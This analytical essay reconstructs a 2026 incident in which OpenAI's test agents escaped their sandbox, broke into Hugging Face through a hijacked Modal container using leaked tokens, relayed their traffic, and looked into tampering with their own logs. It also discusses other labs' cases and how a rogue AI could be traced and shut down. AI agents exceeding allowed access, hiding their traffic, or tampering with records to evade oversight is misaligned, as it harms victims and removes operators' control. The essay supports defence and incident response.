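The agents did most of the damage over one weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the number of recovered actions by day, and 7,677 of them (44%) fell on Saturday 11 July. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. A cloud provider that gave its customer 24 hours to answer a complaint, as AWS normally does, would still have been waiting for a reply when the agents gained that control.

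Hugging Face's defences ended the intrusion on 13 July, but the tests at OpenAI kept running for another six days and three hours. During that time, agents attacked OpenAI's research network and gained administrator access to part of it. OpenAI began stopping the tests because of the alert on 19 July, before it knew of any connection to Hugging Face. So tracing the intrusion showed who was behind it but didn't stop the agents.

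### What Hugging Face could see

The agents ran much of the attack from a container on the Modal platform that belonged to a customer uninvolved in the tests. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer had published an application that let anyone on the internet compile and run code without logging in. Bubna, Modal's technology chief, confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the agents had used this application. Modal says they never got out of the container or into Modal's platform.

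The agents reached the container through a server at OpenAI that normally supplied software packages to the test machines. The main path was therefore:

```
OpenAI test machine
  -> OpenAI's package server
    -> customer's container on Modal
      -> Hugging Face
```

Looking up the source IP address from Hugging Face's connection logs would ordinarily identify Modal, or the cloud provider Modal rents from, not OpenAI.

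The agents also used ordinary web services to pass messages. OpenAI (2026) lists sites for sharing text, services that take screenshots of web pages, and request-capture services, which give a user a temporary web address and store anything sent to it. According to noze, the agents used more than a hundred single-use request-capture addresses and never set up their own C2 server. Investigators therefore couldn't look for one dedicated server and ask its hosting company to shut it down.

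Some of the messages were on Hugging Face itself. A program the agents had installed on its servers checked a public dataset there for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place. Hugging Face could therefore look up the accounts and addresses behind these messages in its own records. That may not have helped much, because the agents used login tokens that real Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and they could upload through a relay.

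Hugging Face did get one step further back by retrieving some of the agents' logs from the container on Modal while it was stopping the intrusion. It based its reconstruction on those logs. It probably had them before it went public, because *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which it published on 16 July, mentions an attacker log of more than 17,000 events, close to the 17,600 actions in the later reconstruction.

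If so, Hugging Face had traced the attack to the relay and read a detailed record of what happened there, but still didn't know who was responsible. It could tell from the agents' behaviour that they were an automated system, apparently built on software for security research. It didn't know which AI model they used, and considered both a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and a freely downloadable model without any. In fact, OpenAI was testing its own models with reduced safeguards.

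### How the two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, but OpenAI's later technical report gives the 17th.

The alert two days later was about unusual requests from accounts connected with the package server. OpenAI traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. It also found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to a user whose login details had leaked online.

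OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face among the files from that account. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face so that the credentials could be replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. It had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation.

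Each of these clues has another possible explanation:

| Clue | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | Two unrelated intruders stole the same credentials |
| OpenAI's hostname in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI was another target of the same attacker |
| The same Organization 1 account in both investigations | Its login details had leaked, so several people could have used it |

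Based on the credentials, OpenAI concluded only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname and the account made that much more likely, because three such coincidences at once would be improbable.

But even together, the clues don't show that the intruder came from OpenAI, because they would look the same if an outside criminal had broken into both companies and kept the stolen files in one account. To rule that out, you need OpenAI's internal records, which connect the activity to particular test runs.

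Outsiders have since examined some of those records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had written and done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that 700 of them later took part in the attack. This strongly supports the identification. However, their review didn't cover OpenAI's investigation process, so the account of how the link was made on 20 July comes mainly from OpenAI.

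An outside investigator with a perfect record of the traffic might have traced the break-in from Hugging Face to OpenAI's package server. But hundreds of agents in separate test runs were behind that server, and only OpenAI could work out which of them had done what.

That last step depends on the transcripts being accurate, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete their own. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors rely on. Investigators can compare the transcripts with Hugging Face's copy of the logs from Modal, which came from outside OpenAI.

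The companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents by matching credentials, a hostname and an account name, which they could do because they were talking to each other. OpenAI doesn't mention an IP address among the clues. The companies had also been talking on 17 July. If Hugging Face already had the hostname by then, a fuller exchange might have identified the agents three days earlier, but OpenAI's report doesn't include the date Hugging Face found it.

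### What a report to Modal could have shown

If the attacking address belonged to a larger cloud company that rents machines to Modal, that company's records would probably have let it trace an abuse report from Hugging Face only as far as Modal. Modal would then have had to continue the trace.

| Question for Modal | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whose container was it? | Modal later tied the activity to one customer's application, but hasn't named the customer publicly | Modal could have found the container from an address, port and time, if it kept the necessary records |
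| Who was sending code to it? | Agents reached it through OpenAI's package server | Request logs might have contained that server's outgoing address, or the address of another relay |
| Who controlled that address? | OpenAI ran the package server itself | A registry lookup might have led to OpenAI or only to a cloud it rents from |

The second question is the hardest. The application accepted code from anyone, so its logs could include submissions from people with no part in the attack. Modal would have needed accurate times to pick out the agents' submissions, but the published times disagree. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were running commands with full administrator rights in the container from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. According to OpenAI, they first ran code there at 08:30 and first got those rights at 11:34. A search would have to cover the whole period.

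The agents may also have hidden OpenAI's address from Modal. OpenAI says they sent requests through public web tools, which would put those tools' addresses in the log instead. OpenAI doesn't specify which requests to the container went through such tools.

Tracing the attack through abuse reports might have taken about as long as the two companies took to link it to OpenAI's agents. At two days per company, the rate assumed in the earlier relay example, a trace through the upstream cloud, Modal and OpenAI's hosting provider would take six days. If it had started on 13 July, it would have reached OpenAI on 19 July, a day before the two companies made the link. The trace could have been much faster, because all of these companies were legitimate and had every reason to help. Hugging Face could also have skipped the upstream cloud if the container's logs showed that it was on Modal.

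Modal could have closed the container without knowing who was using it. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first ran code in the container about 44 hours before they first got confidential data from Hugging Face's production servers. Closing the application in that period would have taken away their base before the main break-in. But Hugging Face had little to report yet, so Modal or its customer would have had to notice the misuse. The agents might also have found another base. OpenAI counts four accounts at four services that they used during the incident, apart from the public web tools, although only one of the four served as an outgoing relay.

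It isn't clear whether anyone sent Modal an abuse report. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July mentions outside forensic specialists and a report to law enforcement, but no hosting provider. Neither Modal's note nor OpenAI's technical report mentions a complaint to Modal, and Modal's note doesn't give the date Modal learned of the activity. Hugging Face may still have contacted Modal privately, particularly since it had to deal with the container to stop the intrusion.

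The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the police helped make the link four days later.

### Earlier signs

OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face without permission two months earlier. On 13 May an agent in a training run was looking for a missing file and tried to get it from Hugging Face with a login token that a user had accidentally made public. On 26 May other agents found six more such tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up two small relays there that could pass on web requests. One agent immediately sent a Google search through the first relay.

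OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity, which happened during unrelated work, was connected to the July intrusion. It would probably have been easier to trace than the intrusion. The agents were using a service that gave some of OpenAI's test machines web access, so Hugging Face's logs may well contain an address belonging to that service, with no hijacked container in between. But Hugging Face had less reason to look, because the tokens were valid and its users create repositories all the time. OpenAI published its account of these events on 26 August, three months after they happened.

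OpenAI had its own warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a port scan inside the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, the kind of identification that took 11 days from outside. But they advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package server. It rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July.

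In these cases OpenAI could connect traffic to a test but didn't recognise how serious the behaviour was. The staff who handled the July incident didn't know what the other team had seen in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

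### How other developers found their cases

Anthropic found similar cases by reviewing its own records of more than 141,000 test runs, with intrusions going back to April. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and earlier statements. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. At least three months passed before the public learned of any case from April.

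A review like this works in the opposite direction from an abuse report. The developer starts with a model it knows it was running and searches the transcripts for outside targets, so relays and shared addresses don't hide the source. The review can also find intrusions that the victims never noticed. But it is possible only if the developer kept the transcripts and decides to search them. Another case involving Claude, which Anthropic doesn't count among the four, became known through testers working for the British government.

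Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models got into other companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The confirmations alone don't establish whether the developers or the targets noticed the intrusions first.

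## What this implies for locating a dangerous AI system

OpenAI cooperated once it realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An AI system would be harder to trace if its operator were hiding or if it had no operator. Researchers call the worst cases loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from that year's International AI Safety Report: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Shutting such a system down normally requires finding the computers it runs on.

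A trace can identify the provider and the account whether a person or an AI agent rented the machine. Locating the AI system is harder, because the rented instance may contain very little of it.

### Three machines

An AI agent is a model plus some ordinary software. The software stores the agent's goals and memory, sends them to the model and carries out the commands that come back. When an agent tries a password on somebody's server, this happens:

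1. The agent's software sends the model the task and the results so far.
2. The model, which runs on specialised chips called GPUs, returns a command.
3. The software runs the command itself or passes it to another machine.
4. The machine that runs the command contacts the target, which logs that machine's address.

One computer can do all of this, or three computers in three countries can share the work, but the target sees only the computer that sent the traffic.

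| Machine | Effect of shutting down only this one |
|---|---|
| Sends the traffic | The attack from that address stops, and the agent can look for another relay |
| Runs the agent's software | That agent stops, but a copy of its files can start elsewhere |
| Runs the model | Every agent that relies on it stops until it finds another model |

In July 2026 a container on Modal sent much of the traffic, while the agents' software and models ran on computers under OpenAI's control.

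An agent's software can move much faster than a model can. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay about agents that run on the open-source program OpenClaw, puts the files that make one agent different from another at about 50 kilobytes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top models that anyone can download, the numbers they learned in training, at about a terabyte. At 10 megabits per second, a slow home upload speed, the agent's files take 0.04 seconds to copy and the weights take more than nine days. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection between two data centres, the weights take about 13 minutes.

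Even the owner of a model can have trouble finding every running copy. OpenAI, which had full access to its own records, linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family. It then found another version from the same family, which had been getting little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the intrusion.

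### Where a trace leads

Many agents use a model owned by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, sending requests through its API and paying for what they use. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, point out that such an agent can run on an ordinary laptop. They estimate that a very active one would generate 5 million tokens (pieces of words) a day, costing about $75.

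Suppose Birch's machine vm-42 has 203.0.113.25 to itself again and is running such an agent. Its flow records would show connections to the Paris server and, every few seconds, to a model company. The cloud provider can't read the encrypted requests, but it can give the model company the address, ports and times. The model company can use these to find the requests in its own logs, along with the API key, a secret code that customers send with each request so the company knows whom to bill. Disabling the key cuts the agent off from the model, wherever the agent's software is running. The company can also list the other addresses that used the key, which may reveal more copies of the agent.

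This search can fail for familiar reasons. If 200 machines share the address, several keys may match. If the agent stole the key, the account belongs to a victim. The agent may also have a spare key or switch to another model company. Bollinger and colleagues note that some model companies let business customers turn off storage of requests and answers. Such a company still has to measure usage for billing, so it could probably identify the account, but it couldn't tell what the agent was doing.

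If vm-42 never contacted a model company, it may be a relay or may run a model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented GPUs, and then no model company sees the requests. The cloud provider can still find the account that rents the GPUs. If the agent's software is on another machine, that machine has to keep contacting the GPUs, and the flow records will show this traffic.

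The need for GPUs may not narrow the search much. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that systems close to the frontier need at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and that some designs need 72 or more. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but that a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. A customer renting 16 GPUs wouldn't stand out at a large cloud.

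An agent with an open-weight model can also run on hardware that its operator owns. The IP address then leads to an internet provider and a subscriber, and somebody may have to go to the building to switch the machine off. One specialist Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 had "extremely limited" reasoning. This may not stay true for long. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

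| Arrangement | Most useful record | How to stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| A developer runs its own model | The developer's records of its runs | Stop the run |
| The agent uses a company's API | The company's log of API keys | Disable the key and suspend the agent's machine |
| Open weights on rented GPUs | The cloud's assignment and billing records | Suspend the account |
| Open weights on the operator's own hardware | The internet provider's subscriber records | Seize or disconnect the machine |

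A system with copies in several places may use more than one of these arrangements, so investigators have to follow several traces at once. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests tracking a rogue AI system by its IP address in an emergency. In the paper's optimistic case, the system has spread to only a few data centres, which are easy to find and shut off, but in its pessimistic case, many copies are running on home computers or a botnet, and finding them all could be "effectively impossible".

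No single company can order all the copies to stop, a problem that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises about agents that copy themselves. Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices. He therefore distinguishes between containment, which stops a system from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes it. If investigators suspend ten accounts and later let the customers back in without checking their disks, a copy left on any one of them could start running and copying itself again.

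### A system that nobody reports

Traces usually start with a complaint, and a dangerous AI system may give nobody a reason to complain. It could rent a machine, pay its bills and do work that looks like any other customer's. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares such an agent to an ordinary web application that calls a language model. The provider would have no reason to check its records for that customer, even though they would show exactly which IP addresses the customer had been assigned.

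Bollinger and colleagues therefore favour watching for connections to the companies that run frontier models. The cybersecurity director called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But the researchers acknowledge that legitimate developers now send so much of this traffic that its volume alone is a poor signal. Another interviewee, who had worked in security detection, said that years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically had never really succeeded. Matching known patterns from earlier attacks worked better, but this method is of little use against the first system of its kind.

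Investigators could also look for odd behaviour in what AI systems write. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank CLTR, searched more than 183,000 conversations that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. These users generally knew which product they were using, so nobody had to trace an address. This method would miss an agent that never talks to the public.

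Sometimes a dangerous system's location is known, but nobody realises that it is dangerous. Bollinger and colleagues consider an agent exceeding its instructions inside the organisation that installed it a more immediate risk. They give the example of an AWS coding agent that was supposed to fix a bug in December 2025 and instead deleted and rebuilt a working system, causing a 13-hour outage. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly warns that loss of control would probably be gradual. Faster abuse desks wouldn't help in these cases, because nobody has recognised the problem.

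### Reasons to expect tracing to work

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for relying on cloud providers. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records that connect computer use to real people and companies, partly so that investigators can find out who was responsible after an incident. They also want providers to enforce rules, for example by disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Providers already have billing details and basic data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing power it takes.

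The proposal, however, focuses on customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The agent that spends $75 a day on its model would spend only about $27,000 a year, so the extra oversight would miss it. After a complaint, the provider could still use ordinary billing records to identify the account.

The concentration of AI hardware is another reason for optimism about locating a dangerous system. Barnett reports that a small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance. A system that needs those chips depends on one of the companies that run the data centres. This reasoning holds only if the system can't manage with a weaker model on a few chips elsewhere or steal computing time on someone else's chips.

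One confirmed instance can lead to others, just as one C2 server can lead to a botnet. Investigators could search for the same API key, payment card, files or contacts. In the July case, a shared storage account helped connect the two companies' investigations. A machine-learning engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that agents may also have recognisable habits, such as preferring certain domain names or putting emojis in system health checks.

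A search like this works only if the copies have something in common. Another interviewee observed that agents increasingly write new software for each job, so two copies may not share a file that investigators can search for. The best remaining connection might then be the model they both use, but thousands of innocent customers may use it too.

### Reasons to expect it to fail

An AI system can use the same relays and stolen accounts that make human attackers hard to trace, as the July agents did.

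The July case is weaker evidence for this argument than it seems, because the agents left detailed logs on Modal. They were trying to solve a test, and a system trying to avoid capture would presumably be more careful. Nobody knows how consistently such a system could stay careful over months, when one reused key might expose it.

Speed also matters because agents can finish an attack before anyone reads the complaint. Tracing them afterwards can't undo a theft, but it can prevent the next attack. Delay therefore matters most when a single attack would be catastrophic.

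The logs used for tracing may become less trustworthy. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that AI agents increasingly help run the infrastructure that governments would use to stop AI, including the software that schedules jobs and checks identities. If agents' combined permissions let them decide which programs run, a provider could lose control of the tools it needs for a shutdown. At least some logs should therefore be kept out of the agents' reach.

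If nobody can find the system, the remaining options are crude. Barnett cites a report by Vermeer of the research organisation RAND that examines shutting down the global internet, or using electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. Either could do enormous harm to people with no connection to the system, and Barnett thinks even these measures might not work.

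Much of the disagreement depends on whether the system relies on a few companies that keep good records. An agent that calls a commercial API from a large cloud relies on at least two such companies, so I would give more weight to the case for tracing that kind of agent than to the case against it.

 For open-weight models scattered across private hardware, the case against is stronger.

### A race against a moving system

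Suppose that a system stays on each host for a random length of time, 24 hours on average, and then moves. If it is equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that it is still there after t hours is

exp(−t / 24).

| Time the trace takes | Chance that the system is still there |
|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 90% |
| 6 hours | 78% |
| 24 hours | 37% |
| 72 hours | 5% |

The calculation assumes that there is only one copy of the system, that the trace always succeeds and takes the same time, and that the provider shuts the host down as soon as the trace ends. It also assumes that the system doesn't know about the trace. A provider that emails its customer before acting could alert the system, which may be reading the customer's email.

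The 24-hour figure is invented, and no good measurements exist to replace it. The July agents used the container on Modal from 9 July until at least 12 July. If three days were the average stay, the system would still be in place after a 6-hour trace 92% of the time and after a 72-hour trace 37% of the time.

Changing the other assumptions can matter just as much:

- If trace times vary as randomly as the system's stays, with an average of 72 hours, the chance of success is 24 / (24 + 72), or 25%. Some traces finish early, so the average time makes the odds look worse than they are.
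- If the trace has to get through three relays, each with an 80% chance of success, the 78% for a 6-hour trace falls to 0.512 × 0.78, or 40%.
- If there are ten copies that move independently, and investigators trace them all at once in 6 hours, the chance of catching every one is 0.78 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 8%. On average they would catch about eight of the ten.

Investigators who arrive after the system has moved can continue the search if the old host's flow records show where it copied itself. They would soon catch up if each trace took 6 hours, but if each took 72 hours, the system would move three times on average during each trace and they would fall further behind with each one.

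Investigators can avoid much of the race to find an agent before it moves by tracing something that changes less often than its host. If an agent changes hosts every day but uses the same API key for a month, a trace that takes 72 hours to identify the key will usually still be in time to stop the agent.

### Making the trace faster

Emergency contacts would reduce the time a report spends waiting. A trace through three companies takes 72 hours if each takes a day, but six hours if each has someone on duty who can answer in two. In the example above, that raises the chance of success from 5% to 78%. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* makes a similar recommendation, that cloud companies could have staff responsible for AI risks and formal routes for escalating a problem. The person on duty would need access to assignment records and the authority to suspend a customer,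 because someone who can only open a ticket would save very little time.

An emergency line would also make false reports more tempting. Providers could accept urgent reports only from organisations they have vetted in advance, and require a digital signature on each one so that overnight staff don't have to work out who sent it. A signed report could still be wrong, because honest reporters can be mistaken, as happened in the 2024 attack on Tor. The provider should still look for the connection in its own flow records. While it checks, it could block the machine's traffic to the target and save a copy of the machine's memory.

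Identifiers for AI agents, such as signed labels on their web requests, would help trace a program to whoever is responsible for it. Bollinger and colleagues describe a similar idea, marking text so that other systems can detect that it came from an agent. Labels would make it easier to identify malfunctioning agents that don't conceal their identity, which may be most of the cases an abuse desk sees, but they would help little with systems that do.

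Tracing an API key doesn't require the agent's cooperation. A model company would accept an IP address, port and time from a cloud provider, find the key, and disable it if the evidence was good enough. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies plan how to detect servers that call language models often, and that model companies plan how to recognise and block requests from agents that spread. The companies would have to agree on what they may tell each other about their customers, though the model company doesn't need the cloud customer's name to find the key. This proposal can't help with open-weight models, and an agent that divides its requests among several model companies would require a search at each.

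Of these proposals, emergency contacts and API-key tracing look most useful as a first step. They mostly use records that companies already need for billing, and they work even if the agent is hostile.

Rehearsals would show whether any of this works. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as senior US security officials and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for organisations to prepare together before an emergency.

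A technical rehearsal could measure how long it takes to look up an address. Exercises for senior officials don't measure this, though they can reveal who has the authority to act. With the companies' permission, a test team could put a harmless agent on a rented machine, send its traffic through a relay at another cloud and report the relay's address at an inconvenient hour. Each company would record when it received the report, found the account and passed the case on. The team could repeat the test with a shared address, a missing source port or an agent that moves after six hours. Companies might do better in a test they have agreed to than in a real emergency, so the results would be closer to a best case.

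Many traces would cross borders, and a new treaty could take years. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that international organisations could develop protocols for AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. Such a protocol could at least list whom to call in each country, though it couldn't make a company hand over records that local law protects.

### Incident-reporting deadlines

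California and New York have set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list SB 53 among several recent legal frameworks that deal with loss of control. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

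These deadlines are long compared with the time available for a trace. In the example with an average stay of 24 hours, the chance that a system is still on the same host is 5% after 72 hours and practically zero after 15 days. Even under California's 24-hour rule, that chance would fall to 37% before tracing began.

The reporting deadlines also start too late to help with the first part of a trace, because a developer can't report an incident until it discovers one. In July, OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after it ended. OpenAI announced the link the next day, well within either deadline, so a stricter deadline would not have sped up the identification.

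Hugging Face and Modal were better placed to find early evidence, but these reporting duties fall on the developers of large AI models, not on victims or the companies whose machines the models pass through. The reports go to the state, which would then have to contact a cloud provider before anyone could suspend a machine.

A report that arrives after three days can still be useful if it includes addresses, times, account names and file signatures. Other companies could use these details to search their records for the same system, if the state passes them on before those records expire. If the system is still moving, the developer should call the cloud provider first and file the report afterwards.
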